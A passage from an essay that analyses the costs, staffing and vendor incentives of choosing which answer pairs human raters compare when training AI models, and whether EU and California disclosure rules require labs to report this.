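These savings are probably too high for a leading lab, because DeepMind's baseline was a lab that collects all its ratings before training. Anthropic was already updating its models roughly once a week in 2022, and Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2 as new ratings came in. Both got some of the benefit without computing which pairs to show raters, so better selection alone would probably save them less.

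To find out whether selection pays, a lab can divide its extra costs by the number of ratings saved. This gives the price per rating at which it breaks even. Suppose the method takes one engineer-year, at $600,000, and $50,000 of extra computing. In the last column, it also delays a product, at a cost of $2 million. All these costs are illustrative:

| Ratings saved out of 200,000 | Break-even price without delay | Break-even price with delay |
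|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | $3.61 | $14.72 |
| 100,000 | $6.50 | $26.50 |
| 40,000 | $16.25 | $66.25 |
| 10,000 | $65 | $265 |

At crowdworker prices, selection costs more than it saves in all of these cases. At $100 a rating, it saves money overall in every case except the one that combines the smallest saving with a delay. For a careful rater at $5, whether it saves money depends on how well selection works, and the experiments give conflicting results on that.

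If the lab can reuse the software for five training runs, the engineering cost falls to $120,000 a run, and the break-even price for saving 100,000 ratings drops from $6.50 to $1.70 per rating. If AI agents did three-quarters of the engineering work for a single run, the break-even price would be $2.

The computing cost is modest for ordinary answers. DeepMind's method writes 16 responses to each prompt instead of two, but 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each need fewer responses in total than 200,000 prompts with two. If selection only halves the number of ratings, to 100,000, the lab has to generate 1.2 million more responses. At Llama 3's average length of 284 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), that is about 340 million tokens. *Behold Mythos!* gives the public price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens of output, so the extra responses would cost about $17,000 at retail.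 A lab running its own model would presumably pay less.

That calculation changes for AI agents. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens while completing a programming task, one attempt costs $25 at the same price per token. Making 14 extra attempts to find an informative pair would cost $350, more than the expert's fee for comparing the pair.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. At 64 ratings per update, 20,000 ratings take 313 rounds. If 64 raters are on call and each rating takes ten minutes, the rating alone takes 52 hours. Keeping a thousand processors idle for that long, at $4 an hour each, would cost about $208,000. At about 4,400 comparisons a week, the pace of Anthropic's weekly updates in 2022, the same ratings would take about a month. If a vendor returned each batch the next day, the 313 rounds would take most of a year.

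A lab can avoid most of this delay by keeping its weekly rounds and computing only which pairs to include in the next batch. It would probably lose some of the benefit, since Asghari and colleagues report that performance improves more when updates are more frequent. But the calculation could run while the lab prepares the batch, and raters would notice no difference.

Labs may also prefer to use the gain from a better design to improve their models. Llama 2's reward models were still improving when the data ran out, so Meta could have used more informative ratings to improve them further instead of buying fewer ratings. A method that saves no money could therefore still be worth adopting if it improves the final model enough to justify the work.

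### Staff and vendors

At least one leading lab, Google DeepMind, has the necessary specialists. Asghari and colleagues belong to its Efficient Agent Team, and some of them had already published on uncertainty and exploration. Their method would be hard for another group to reproduce because they developed it by trial and error and deliberately left many of the required details out of their paper.

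The method may also require a lab to change how it trains. Versions without a reward model did not perform competitively in DeepMind's tests. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, which doesn't need a reward model, because DPO used less computing than the standard reinforcement learning algorithm and performed better. Meta built reward models for other purposes, but it would still have had to reorganize its training to follow DeepMind's approach.

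AI agents now do much of the programming at leading labs, which makes a complicated selection rule easier to build. But labs still need people who can judge whether the rule works, which includes deciding which comparison to run and noticing when a model gets worse even as its win rate rises. Someone also has to persuade colleagues to risk a training run on the new method. In the July 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones.

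Data vendors have less reason to help. A vendor that charges $5 a rating earns $1 million from 200,000 ratings but only $100,000 from 20,000, so it is unlikely to suggest a method that needs fewer ratings. The lab could offer a higher price for harder comparisons. At $15 each, the 20,000 ratings would cost $300,000, which would still save the lab $700,000 that the vendor would otherwise have earned.

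How a lab pays raters also affects the data it gets. Anthropic's researchers found in 2022 that they could more easily encourage high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where they paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. A selection rule that sends raters difficult pairs could work badly if they are paid by the task, because they would earn less per hour unless they rushed.

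Choosing a good vendor may matter more than choosing the right pairs of answers to compare. Meta's researchers found that example answers from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance. A manager who has to improve the data this quarter might start by comparing vendors, because that requires no new algorithm.

### What regulators and outside testers ask

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed disclosure rule. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the rule is meant to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. A novelist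 may want to know whether a company trained on her books, but she has no particular need to know which pairs of answers its raters compared.

The form reflects that purpose. It has boxes for the type and approximate amount of data, the date of the latest material, and whether the data came from sources such as public datasets, web crawlers, users or AI models. Anthropic mentions preference data in its completed form only because one box is for a general description of the content. No box covers how the company chose the data to be rated.

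Many companies were slow to publish even this. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI and Google had given only very brief descriptions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Maynard later counted completed forms for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the form, though Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, runs a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which still lists models for which the lab could not find a summary, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

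California's Training Data Transparency Act requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their data. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data only in broad terms. A lab can meet this requirement by mentioning preference data without explaining how it chose the pairs.

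Voluntary commitments and outside tests mostly address other risks. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, whose data commitments include respecting copyright holders' wishes about text and data mining. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also commits to testing whether models could help cause a catastrophe. The outside testers who worked on Claude Opus 5 assessed the model itself, so they didn't need to know whether the ratings used to train it came from a random draw or an optimal design. Chalkidis asked how developers choose prompts, but could look for the answer only in what the companies had published.
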